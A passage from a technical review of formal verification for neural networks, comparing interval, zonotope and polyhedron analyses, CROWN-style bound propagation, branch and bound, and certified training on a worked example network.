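where the new generator moves the output between the two lines. In Goubault and Putot's *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, a set of course slides that teaches the same three domains, the formula has −λl/2 in place of η, which is the same number at this slope.

For the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 at both ReLUs, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5:

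- x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2
- z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2
- h1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3
- h2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4
- y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4

So y lies in [−1, 3], which proves y ≤ 3. The generator ε2 cancels in the last step, just as x2 cancels in the true formula when both ReLUs are active. The remaining error comes from the ReLUs, which add their own generators, ε3 and ε4. Both can reach 1 together, although no input makes both ReLUs overshoot like that.

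The lower bound of −1 is worse than the interval result, and a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative. It arises because the lower line λz dips below zero when z is negative. A flatter slope raises the lower bound but also raises the upper bound. For any λ from 0 to 0.5, this network's range is computed as [−2λ, 4 − 2λ]. At λ = 0 the zonotope reproduces the interval result, and at 0.25 it gives [−0.5, 3.5]. Goubault and Putot stress that no slope is best in general, and that u/(u − l) only minimizes the enclosing area. Albarghouthi calls the design of such transformers an art. A tool can also run both the interval and zonotope domains and keep the better bound at each end, which here gives [0, 3].

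Each unstable ReLU adds a generator, so the expressions get longer as the analysis moves through the network. Tools limit the computation by merging or dropping generators, which loosens the bounds.

### Polyhedra

The top and bottom edges of a zonotope's ReLU enclosure must be parallel. Chapter 10 removes that restriction. A convex polyhedron is any region that linear inequalities describe, and the book represents it with the same expressions as before but lets inequalities, instead of the fixed range [−1, 1], limit the generators. Affine steps work as for zonotopes and carry the inequalities along. For an unstable ReLU the transformer introduces a new variable h with three constraints:

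- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These form a triangle around the ReLU curve, the smallest convex shape that contains it. For an input in [−2, 2], the triangle has area 2, compared with 4 for the zonotope's parallelogram and 8 for the interval's box.

On the example network, the upper constraints are h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Since h1 and h2 cannot be negative, y lies in [0, 3]. Goubault and Putot apply a restricted kind of polyhedron to a network that begins with the same two ReLUs and their sum, and get the same upper bound, x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

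| Domain | Affine step | Unstable ReLU | Range of y | Proves y ≤ 3? | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | forgets shared inputs | box | [0, 4] | no | no |
| Zonotope | exact | parallelogram | [−1, 3] | yes | no |
| Polyhedron | exact | triangle | [0, 3] | yes | no |
| True range | | | [0, 2] | yes | yes |

None of the three can refute the false claim y ≤ 1.5 either. A range of [0, 3] includes values above 1.5 but does not identify an input that produces one.

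At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, but the triangle also permits 1.5 for each, which makes y = 3 instead of 2. No other convex enclosure of a single ReLU would be tighter, so the only way to do better without splitting cases is to enclose several ReLUs together. Goubault and Putot illustrate this with two ReLUs whose inputs satisfy the same four inequalities as z1 and z2. These inequalities confine (z1, z2) to a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum h1 + h2 is convex in (z1, z2), so it is largest at a corner, where it equals 2. The tightest joint enclosure therefore gives the exact range [0, 2] and proves y ≤ 2.5. The book mentions joint treatment only in passing, in its notes on zonotopes.

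Polyhedra take more computation than zonotopes. Computing a bound takes one sum with a zonotope, but with a polyhedron it requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The ReLU rule needs two bounds, l and u, for every ReLU. Many tools therefore use restricted polyhedra, whose bounds they can compute without a linear-programming solver.

The chapter's ReLU rule lacks separate cases for ReLUs that are always active or always inactive, so a student who programs it as printed will get an unsound verifier. Suppose x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], so that z1 lies in [0.25, 1.25]. At z1 = 0.5 the constraints require h1 ≥ 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.3125. No value of h1 satisfies both, so the analysis omits a real behaviour of the network. Adding the two missing cases from the zonotope chapter fixes the error.

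The book works through x + (−x) with intervals and zonotopes but never works through a network with the polyhedron domain. Beginners would benefit from reading Goubault and Putot's slides alongside it, since the slides trace small networks through the domains and include exercises on them.

### Proving that a classifier is robust

Chapter 11 uses the domains for verification in three steps. The verifier represents the precondition as a shape, propagates the shape through the network, and checks the postcondition on the result. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the allowed images form a box, which all three domains can represent exactly. The precondition of the aircraft property from chapter 3 is also a box, because it limits each input separately.

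With intervals, the verifier checks that the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. If the scores of two labels lie in [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], the network always picks the second label. If the second interval were [0.15, 0.4], the two would overlap and the check would be inconclusive.

Bounding the scores separately and then comparing them brings the dependency problem back. Goubault and Putot use what amounts to the example network with two outputs, o1 = h1 + h2 and o2 = h1 − h2, where the classifier chooses label 1 if o1 ≥ o2. Each coordinate of the input (1, 0) may change by up to r. For r = 0.1, intervals put o1 in [1.6, 2.4] and o2 in [−0.4, 0.4], which proves robustness. For r = 0.3, they give [0.8, 3.2] and [−1.2, 1.2], which overlap, so the proof fails. The slides leave students to work out whether zonotopes succeed.

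With r = 0.3 both ReLUs are always active, so the analysis is exact and gives o1 = 2 + 0.6ε1 and o2 = 0.6ε2. The book's method is to subtract one expression from the other and check the lower bound. The difference here is 2 + 0.6ε1 − 0.6ε2, which is at least 0.8, so the proof succeeds. Label 1 wins for every input, because o1 − o2 = 2·h2 is never negative, but the proof with intervals fails once r reaches 0.25.

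The book's printed test for polyhedra is reversed. To show that label y always beats label j, it uses a solver to check whether the constraints allow y's score to exceed j's, but a "yes" shows only that y wins at some point satisfying the constraints. The solver should instead check whether the constraints allow y's score to be less than or equal to j's. If they don't, the proof succeeds.

A limit on the change in each pixel does not suit every kind of noise. The book shows a handwritten 7 with one bright dot added. The dot changes one pixel from 0 to 1, so a per-pixel limit would have to be 1, which would also allow all-black and all-white images. The Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) works better here, since a limit of 1 allows one pixel to change completely or many to change a little. But the allowed images then form a ball, which none of the three domains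 can represent exactly. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A polyhedron with more faces can fit the ball more closely, but it needs more constraints.

### Swapping words in a sentence

The book's other application is text. A network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and replacing "amazing" with "outstanding" should not change the label. Each word w has a finite set S_w of permitted substitutes, which includes w itself. The property is that the label stays the same for every combination of permitted substitutes.

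The set of sentences is finite, so one could in principle test them all. But with five substitutes for each word, there are six choices per position, so a ten-word sentence has 6^10 variants, or about 60 million, and a twenty-word sentence has more than 3 × 10^15.

The book represents each word by a number and takes, for each position, the interval from the smallest to the largest number in its set. Ten intervals then cover all 60 million sentences, and the verifier builds them from only 60 numbers. In practice a network represents each word by a long list of numbers, so each position has a box instead of an interval. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, and a proof has to cover those too. The method therefore depends on similar words having similar numbers. Trained representations usually have this property, but with arbitrary ones the boxes could be too large to be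 useful.

Chapter 11 does not specify the network. The classic design for text, introduced in chapter 2, is the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and feeds its state back into itself. It makes one pass per word, so for a ten-word sentence the verifier can write out ten copies of the recurrent node in a row and analyse an ordinary network without loops. Replacing one word with another keeps the length fixed, but a property that allowed extra words would need a separate network for each length. The verifier overestimates the set of states each copy can produce and passes that set to the next copy, so errors can build up along the sentence.

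In 2021, Albarghouthi saw only early evidence that such proofs work for text. Nearly all the work concerned small changes to pixels, and it was unclear whether the methods would extend to rotated images or malware detection.

### Does an easily verified network always exist?

Intervals fail even on the small example network, so their success on large networks needs explaining. The book closes chapter 11 with two theoretical papers on this question. Both extend the universal approximation theorem, which holds that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

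Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a version for intervals in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). For any continuous function f on such a region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f and whose computed interval, on every box of inputs, has both ends within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. A trained network is itself a continuous function, so for any robust network that interval analysis cannot verify, there is another that behaves almost identically and that interval analysis can verify.

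Interval analysis can give tight bounds for one network and loose bounds for another that computes the same function. Baader and colleagues give two networks for a function that stays between 0 and 1. On inputs from 0 to 1, interval analysis returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other.

The example network shows how this can happen. Add one more ReLU and output

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y)

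This leaves y unchanged if it is at most 2 and replaces any larger value with 2. Since y never exceeds 2 on the square of allowed inputs, y′ and y are equal there. Interval analysis still finds y in [0, 4], but then 2 − y lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU in [0, 2], and y′ in [0, 2], which is the exact range. Interval analysis can now prove both y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5.

The proof concerns y′, and it applies to y only if we already know that y never exceeds 2. The theorem likewise does not make an existing network easier to verify.

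Clipping the final output tightens the bounds for one box. The theorem requires tight bounds on every box, so its proof uses clipping many times. The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds one small network for each, clipped so that the slice never contributes more than its height. On a given box, a slice well below the minimum of f contributes exactly its full height, and a slice well above the maximum contributes exactly zero. Only the few slices near the minimum and the maximum can introduce an error.

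In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to nearly every activation function in use, including sigmoid and tanh. They also examined the size of the resulting network, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs because the construction lays a grid over the inputs and builds a small sub-network for each cell. With ten grid steps per pixel, an image of 28 by 28 pixels would need 10^784 cells.

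A hardness result limits how far the construction can be improved. Wang and colleagues considered networks whose output lies between 0 and 1 and asked how hard it is to find the output range to within δ. If δ is at least 1/2, the answer "exactly 1/2" is always close enough, but for any smaller δ the problem is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose maximum output is above 1/2 + δ if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ if it has none, so even a rough estimate of the range solves the puzzle. A fast way to convert any network into a compact one that intervals can analyse would provide such estimates, so none exists unless P = NP. This rules out only polynomial-time conversion. The exponential growth is known only for the existing construction, which is why the book calls it "likely".

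Albarghouthi adds that the theorem also covers domains more precise than intervals, as do Wang and colleagues, who include zonotopes among them. But zonotopes that use the book's ReLU rule can give looser bounds than intervals. On the example network, they gave a lower bound of −1 where intervals gave 0. The theorem does cover zonotopes that use slope 0 at every unstable ReLU, because their bounds are never looser than those of intervals.

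*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives three labelled points on a line and proves that, for any ReLU network that classifies them, there is a true robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This later result is compatible with the existence theorem because it requires a proof for every interval that stops short of the border between two labels, however close it comes. A continuous network's output must shrink towards zero near that border, so no fixed tolerance δ is small enough for all those intervals. If one leaves a fixed gap around the border, the existence theorem applies again.

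Even with a gap, a network may need more than one hidden layer for intervals to verify it. The same paper considers points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, where each label must hold within a distance α of its point. A network with one hidden layer can classify all the points robustly, but intervals cannot prove this for any such network once there are 2/α + 5 points or more (rounding 2/α up), which is nine points for α = 0.5.

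Both theorems concern exact real numbers, and their constructions need very large weights that a computer may be unable to store. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. For any target function, some network matches its rounded values exactly, and interval analysis returns the network's exact minimum and maximum on every box. This holds even without an activation function, because rounding is itself nonlinear.

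So suitable networks exist, and the poor record of verifiable networks has another cause. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find a suitable network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser missed the solution. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Hwang and colleagues put the accuracy of ordinary networks above 99 per cent and that of the best provably robust ones below 63 per cent. Chapter 12 of the book covers training networks so that such proofs succeed.

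## Tutorials on linear bound propagation

The polyhedron domain proved y ≤ 3 for the example network, but on deeper networks it requires solving a linear program for every bound. Linear bound propagation instead encloses each ReLU between two lines, one above the curve and one below, and bounds the output using only matrix multiplications. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version. Two months later, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which derives nearly the same method from abstract interpretation.

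### Four tutorials and their readers

Zhang, first author on the CROWN paper, presented 55 slides on the method in June 2021, with some key terms in Chinese as well as English. The talk runs from adversarial examples to complete verification. It assumes knowledge of matrices and gradients and some familiarity with norms, which measure the size of a change to the input.

Cheng teaches the same material in the course Trustworthy Machine Learning, to students who have already studied attacks on networks. The first set of slides derives CROWN. The second, *Test-time Integrity (verification) part 2*, adds better slopes and case splitting, then covers randomized smoothing.

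Zhongkui Ma's *A Guide to Neural Network Verification* is a website with ten pages on methods. The two relevant here are *Bound Propagation Approaches* and *Branch-and-Bound Verification*, and both include advice on when to use each method. Readers need to know matrix notation and, in places, the vocabulary of abstract interpretation.

The tutorial at the software engineering conference ASE 2025 in Seoul starts roughly where the others stop. It takes the bounding method as given and teaches how to search through the cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind the tutorial and includes a small worked example.

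### Two lines for each ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU h = ReLU(z), whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The upper line is the top edge of the polyhedron domain's triangle, which joins the two ends of the curve:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

No straight line gives a tighter upper bound. A valid line has to be at or above the curve at both ends, so it is at or above this line everywhere in between.

The lower line passes through the origin:

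h ≥ αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1

The line αz is a lower bound on h = max(0, z) for every α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. The triangle's two lower edges correspond to α = 0 and α = 1. Keeping both edges makes a linear program necessary. With only one line above and one below, a verifier can replace h by one of those lines.

In the example network, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU satisfies αz ≤ h ≤ 0.5z + 1.

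### Substituting back to the input

CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound on the example network:

1. y = h1 + h2
2. Replace each h by its upper line: y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2
3. Replace each z by its definition: y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2
4. Insert the largest value of x1: y ≤ 3

The input x2 cancels in step 3 because it is still a variable. Interval analysis replaces variables with numerical bounds at every layer, so it adds 2 and 2 and gets 4.

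Step 2 is simple because both ReLUs enter y with a positive weight. In general, an upper bound uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative, and a lower bound does the opposite. For example, an upper bound on h1 − h2 uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2, because subtracting an underestimate of h2 overestimates the difference.

With matrices, the calculation for the example network is

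(1 1) · diag(0.5, 0.5) · W = (1 0)

where W holds the weights of the first layer and the diagonal matrix holds the slopes of the chosen lines. The result contains the coefficients of x1 and x2 in the bound x1 + 2. Deeper networks add more weight matrices and more diagonal matrices to the product. Zhang compares this with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training. Backpropagation multiplies by 1 at each active ReLU and by 0 at each inactive one, while CROWN multiplies by the slope of a line. If the input can't vary at all, every ReLU is stable and the coefficients are exactly the gradient.

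According to Zhang's slides, linear bound propagation takes about as much computation as backpropagation if l and u are known for every ReLU. In a deep network, computing those bounds requires a separate set of backward passes for each layer. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a total computation proportional to m²n³, which is still far less than an exact method requires. They computed bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

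Step 4 has a closed form for other shapes of input region too. For a box, the largest change in the linear function is the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the permitted change in that input. For a ball, Hölder's inequality gives the largest change, which in the Euclidean case is the length of the coefficient vector times the radius. CROWN can therefore use a Euclidean ball without first enclosing it in a box, as Albarghouthi's three domains must. If the inputs of the example network come from the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), then z1 and z2 stay within ±√2, each upper line becomes 0.5z + √2/2, and y ≤ x1 + √2, which is at most 2.42. This proves y ≤ 2.5 on the disc, whereas the same method on the surrounding square proves only y ≤ 3.

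DeepPoly uses the same kind of lines and also stores an interval for each neuron. According to *Bound Propagation Approaches*, DeepPoly updates its bounds at each layer on the way back, while CROWN substitutes all the way to the input. Stopping before the input can give a tighter bound. For example, interval analysis already gives h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, so stopping at that layer gives y ≥ 0, while CROWN may get a looser bound.

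### Choosing the lower slope

For a lower bound on y, CROWN replaces each h by αz. If both slopes are equal, this gives

y ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1

Slope 1 gives y ≥ −2, and slope 0 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. The upper bound is 3 in both cases because it uses only the upper lines.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the curve. Their certified regions were up to 26 per cent larger than those of an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which gives both lines the same slope. On the example network, u and |l| are both 2, so slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas, and the rule gives slope 1, the worse choice. But always using slope 0 would also be a poor rule. If x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1], both ReLUs are still unstable, with inputs in [−0.5, 2]. Slope 1 now gives y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ 1, which is exact, while slope 0 gives only y ≥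 0.

The best slope depends on the network, the region and the property, so *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses an optimiser to find it. The method, now called α-CROWN, treats every lower slope as a parameter and improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and the result will still be sound.

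On the example network, both slopes start at 1, which gives the lower bound 2·x1. This bound is lowest at x1 = −1, for instance at (−1, 0), where z1 and z2 are both −1, so lowering either slope raises the bound there. Lowering both slopes from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25 raises the bound's minimum from −2 to −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.

*Bound Propagation Approaches* reports a "convex barrier", a theorem that methods of this kind can't be tighter than linear programming. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN is sometimes tighter than the linear programs that verifiers normally use. These results are consistent because the barrier applies only if both methods start from the same bounds l and u for every neuron. Most verifiers compute l and u once with a fast method and keep them fixed, but α-CROWN can tighten them too.

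The clipped network from the previous section, y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), shows the difference. A lower bound on y′ needs an upper line for the last ReLU, and that line depends on the range of 2 − y. With slope 1 in the first layer, y lies in [−2, 3] and 2 − y in [−1, 4]. The upper line is then 0.8(2 − y + 1), which gives y′ ≥ 0.8y − 0.4. If this range is kept, even the best slopes give only y′ ≥ −0.4, and so does a linear program. If the optimiser instead sets the first-layer slopes to 0 when computing the range, 2 − y lies in [−1, 2], the line is flatter, and the bound becomes y′ ≥ (2/3)y ≥ 0, which is exact.

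Ma's guide contradicts itself on how the methods compare. One passage states as a theorem that DeepPoly's bounds are never looser than those of zonotopes, and places CROWN in the same class. A later passage says, correctly, that no formal ranking of the methods exists. On the example network, CROWN with its own slope rule gives y ≥ −2, which is looser than the y ≥ −1 from zonotopes. This doesn't depend on the tie between u and |l|. If x1 may go up to 1.1, u is strictly larger than |l|, and CROWN still gives −2, against about −1.02 for zonotopes.

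### Proving y ≤ 2.5 by cases

Better slopes can't prove y ≤ 2.5, since the upper bound doesn't depend on them. Branch and bound instead picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. In each case that ReLU is linear, so the bound often gets tighter. The method splits a case again only if its bound isn't good enough.

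| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | x1 + 2 | 3 | undecided |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | undecided |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

When z1 ≤ 0, h1 is zero and only the approximation of h2 remains. When z1 ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, reached at the input (1, 1), so this case must be split on z2. The three cases marked "proved" cover the whole square. A constraint solver needed the same three cases, but here five short calculations replace it.

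A verifier can also split the input region, and *Branch-and-Bound Verification* presents both options. For the example network, three pieces again suffice: with x1 in [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], the bounds are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. But input splitting can never prove the true bound y ≤ 2. Any box that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains inputs where z2 is negative and inputs where it is positive, so h2 is unstable there and its upper line is above zero at the corner. The bound is therefore always slightly more than 2, whereas splitting on ReLUs gives exactly 2 after two splits. Input splitting also scales as badly with the number of inputs as it did for intervals, so Xu and colleagues split on ReLUs.

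Even after every ReLU has been split, plain bound propagation can leave a true claim undecided. Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two identical ReLUs, whose output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0, so the claim that it is at most 0.5 is true. In the case where the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the output becomes x, and plain bound propagation gives an upper bound of 1. The conditions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 leave only x = 0, but the calculation ignores them and takes the maximum over all of [−1, 1].

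Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for this reason. They fix this by occasionally calling a linear-programming solver, when the search is stuck, to detect cases that no input satisfies. They proved that this restores completeness, provided the solver checks every case that can't be split further.

The second remedy, β-CROWN, puts the conditions into the bound itself. In the case above, x ≤ 0, so −βx is never negative for any β ≥ 0, and adding it keeps the upper bound valid:

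x ≤ x − βx = (1 − β)·x

With β = 1 this is 0, and the proof succeeds. Each split has its own β, which the verifier optimises together with the slopes. Of the four tutorials, Zhang's motivates this step best, because it first explains why plain CROWN fails.

The paper behind the ASE tutorial does not address this problem. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues argue that branch and bound is complete because the network is linear once every ReLU is split, so any counterexample the verifier reports must be real. This holds if the verifier enforces the conditions that define each case. In the two-ReLU network, plain CROWN would report x = 1 as a counterexample, although the actual output there is 0.

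### Which case comes next

The choice of which ReLU to split is one of two that determine how much work branch and bound does. Suppose the example network's output were h1 + h2 + 0.1·ReLU(x2), where the third ReLU contributes very little. Splitting on z1 and then z2 still proves that the output is at most 2.5 in five calculations. Splitting on the third ReLU first barely changes the bound, and both halves then need the whole proof, so plain bound propagation takes 11 calculations. Verifiers therefore score the ReLUs. BaBSR, the rule that Xu and colleagues use, estimates how much each split would tighten the bound and picks the ReLU with the highest score.

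The other choice is which open case to examine next. The order does not change the number of cases when the property is true, because all of them need a proof, but it can matter a great deal when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search. Each bound also provides a candidate counterexample, an input where the bound is largest. The bound x1 + 2 is largest where x1 = 1, and running the example network on (1, 0) gives 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5 before any split.

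On harder problems the first candidate counterexample is usually not a real one. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues work through a small network whose margin must be positive but has a computed lower bound of −2.1. One split produces two cases, with lower bounds of −2 and −1.8. The standard method takes cases in the order they arose and finds a real counterexample after seven calculations. Their method, Oliva, first splits the case with −2, because it seems further from satisfying the property, and finds the counterexample after five.

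Oliva ranks open cases by "suspiciousness", a weighted sum of two quantities. One is how negative the margin is. The other is the number of splits so far, since a violation that persists after many splits is less likely to be a product of the approximation. Always following the top-ranked case can lead the search into a dead end, so a second version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that starts out random and gradually becomes greedy. At each fork the search chooses at random with probability

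exp(−d/T)

where d is the difference in suspiciousness and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. For d = 0.2, this probability is about 82 per cent at T = 1 and about 2 per cent at T = 0.05. A related method, ABONN, explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs (*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes it).

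On 690 problems with small image classifiers, Oliva was up to 80 times as fast as existing tools. The gains were greatest on false properties, as the argument about ordering predicts. The ASE tutorial also covers reusing the splits that worked in a finished search to verify a slightly compressed or repaired version of the network, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*.

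Another way to save work is to shrink a case before splitting it, as *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, 2025) does. In the example network, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 already proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so a counterexample could exist only where x1 is between 0.5 and 1. Recomputing the bound on that strip gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without splitting. On some benchmarks, this technique removed 96 per cent of the cases.

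### Why the method suits graphics processors

Graphics processors are fast at doing the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. Branch and bound with CROWN suits them because every case uses the same weight matrices and differs only in the lines that bound its ReLUs. A verifier can therefore bound hundreds of cases together. A simplex solver is harder to run in parallel because each pivot depends on the one before.

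Zhang estimates that a single problem takes hours with an exact solver, minutes with linear programming and seconds with bound propagation. Bound propagation usually gives looser bounds, so it tends to need more cases. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with a branch-and-bound method that also used the BaBSR rule but solved linear programs. Both had an hour per problem and ran on networks that classify small colour photographs.

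| Network and problems | Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, easy | linear programming | 522.5 s | 585 | 0% |
| Small, easy | α-CROWN on a graphics processor | 11.9 s | 2,589 | 0% |
| Deep | linear programming | 2,855 s | 365 | 54% |
| Deep | α-CROWN on a graphics processor | 81.6 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

On the easy problems, α-CROWN examined more than four times as many cases in about a fortieth of the time. This speed does not remove the exponential growth, however. On the hard problems for the small network, α-CROWN averaged nearly 97,000 cases and still ran out of time on 13 per cent of the problems.

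Stacking can also make the order of the cases matter less. In the seven-step example above, a processor that bounds four cases at once would handle all four second-level cases in one round, so choosing the right one first would not reduce the number of rounds. Order matters again when many more cases are open than fit in a batch.

Splitting combined with relaxations is still the standard approach. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes it as typical of the leading verifiers that propagate bounds, and addresses which ReLU to split.

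### What the tutorials derive and what students compute

| Tutorial | Bounding | Splitting into cases | Work for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | full backward derivation in matrix form | search tree, then β-CROWN with its main theorem but no proof | an online notebook |
| Cheng | the same derivation, with an extra step on the tightest convex shape around a ReLU | branching, bounding and β-CROWN in separate steps | none in the slides |
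| Ma's guide | formulas for intervals, CROWN mostly in words | pseudocode and advice | none |
| ASE | an existing component | the main subject | a hands-on session with the presenters' open-source tool |

Zhang and Cheng are the best sources for the derivation. Zhang's eleven slides on the backward pass change one matrix at a time, so a patient reader can follow them. The relation between slopes and linear programming appears only as a result from another paper, and neither lecturer works through a network with actual numbers.

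The worked example in Ma's guide, x0 − x0, illustrates the dependency problem of intervals, but it contains no ReLU, so it never shows the two lines in use. *Branch-and-Bound Verification* also wrongly presents α and β as the slope and intercept of an adjustable upper line, when α is the slope of the lower line and β enforces a split. Adjusting the upper line would gain nothing, since no valid upper line lies below the standard one. The page's sample program calls its list of open regions a priority queue but takes the newest region first. It also adds new regions without a priority, which would make the next step fail.

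Zhang's notebook uses the auto_LiRPA library to bound the outputs of an 18-layer image classifier. Once the network exists in PyTorch, getting bounds takes about as much effort as getting gradients. This is convenient for users, but the library hides the whole calculation that the lecture has just derived. Students at the ASE session also use a finished tool, but that session teaches the search, which the tool does carry out.

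A calculation by hand would also help students catch an error in Zhang's slides. Slide 18 reverses the sign rule, so the lower bound uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. On the example network this gives y ≥ x1 + 2, and so y ≥ 1 on the whole square. But at (−1, 0) both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0, so a verifier that followed the slide would be unsound.

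## Certified robustness by training and by random noise

The verifiers described so far try to prove properties of a trained network. Their proofs often fail because ordinary training does nothing to keep the bounds tight. A developer who needs a guarantee can use certified training, which optimizes the network so that a simple verifier can prove the guarantee, or randomized smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged and takes a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of each input.

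Chapter 12 of Albarghouthi's book teaches certified training in a few pages, starting from gradient descent. Singh and colleagues give it a whole chapter and include newer methods. Mao's slides, *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2024), cover much of the same material and explain in more depth why the methods work. Albarghouthi gives randomized smoothing one paragraph in the closing chapter, while the University of Pennsylvania course teaches it before preconditions, solvers or intervals.

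### The robust objective and its upper bound

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over m labelled examples:

(1/m) · Σ L(θ, xi, yi)

The loss L measures how bad a prediction is. Gradient descent computes how the loss responds to each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. (The book's opening formula has a slip. It minimises the share of examples where the prediction equals the label, which would reward mistakes.)

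Robust training replaces the loss at each example by the worst loss in a neighbourhood R(xi), for instance all images whose pixels each differ from xi by at most ε:

(1/m) · Σ max { L(θ, z, yi) : z in R(xi) }

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would need it for every example on every pass through the data. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the worst input it finds, which gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound, which Albarghouthi computes by treating the loss as a final node of the network and applying interval analysis to it as well. If the analysis returns [l, u] for the loss, the worst loss is at most u, and training minimises the average u over the examples.

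Gradient descent also requires the derivative of u with respect to each weight. Albarghouthi obtains it by "flattening", which treats the interval rule for ReLU as an ordinary function that maps (l, u) to (max(0, l), max(0, u)). The whole bound computation then becomes a network with the same weights, and standard software can differentiate it. Flattening also works for zonotopes, but not for the polyhedron domain, which calls a linear-programming solver. Singh and colleagues do list DeepPoly and CROWN as trainable, because these replace the solver with formulas.

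The meaning of "adversarial training" varies between texts. Albarghouthi uses the term for the whole approach, while Mao, like Singh and colleagues, uses it only for the version based on attacks.

For a classifier, Singh and colleagues define the loss as the highest wrong score minus the right score, which is negative when the classifier is correct. The interval version subtracts the lowest possible right score from the highest possible wrong one, and it can be positive even when the network is robust. In Goubault and Putot's two-output network from the section on sets of inputs, with a permitted change of 0.3, the right score lies in [0.8, 3.2] and the wrong one in [−1.2, 1.2]. The interval loss is therefore 0.4, although the true worst loss is −0.8, so training would keep changing a network that is already robust. Singh and colleagues call this over-regularization, and it is the main reason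 certified networks lose accuracy.

### Training the example network

To see what the interval loss does to weights, put a factor s in front of x2 in both neurons of the example network:

z1 = x1 + s·x2 and z2 = x1 − s·x2

At s = 1 this is the original network. For s between 0 and 1, each z is at most 1 + s, so interval analysis gives y ≤ 2 + 2s. The true maximum is 2 for every s. It occurs at a corner, and at (1, 1) the output is (1 + s) + (1 − s) = 2.

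| s | Interval bound on y | True maximum | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
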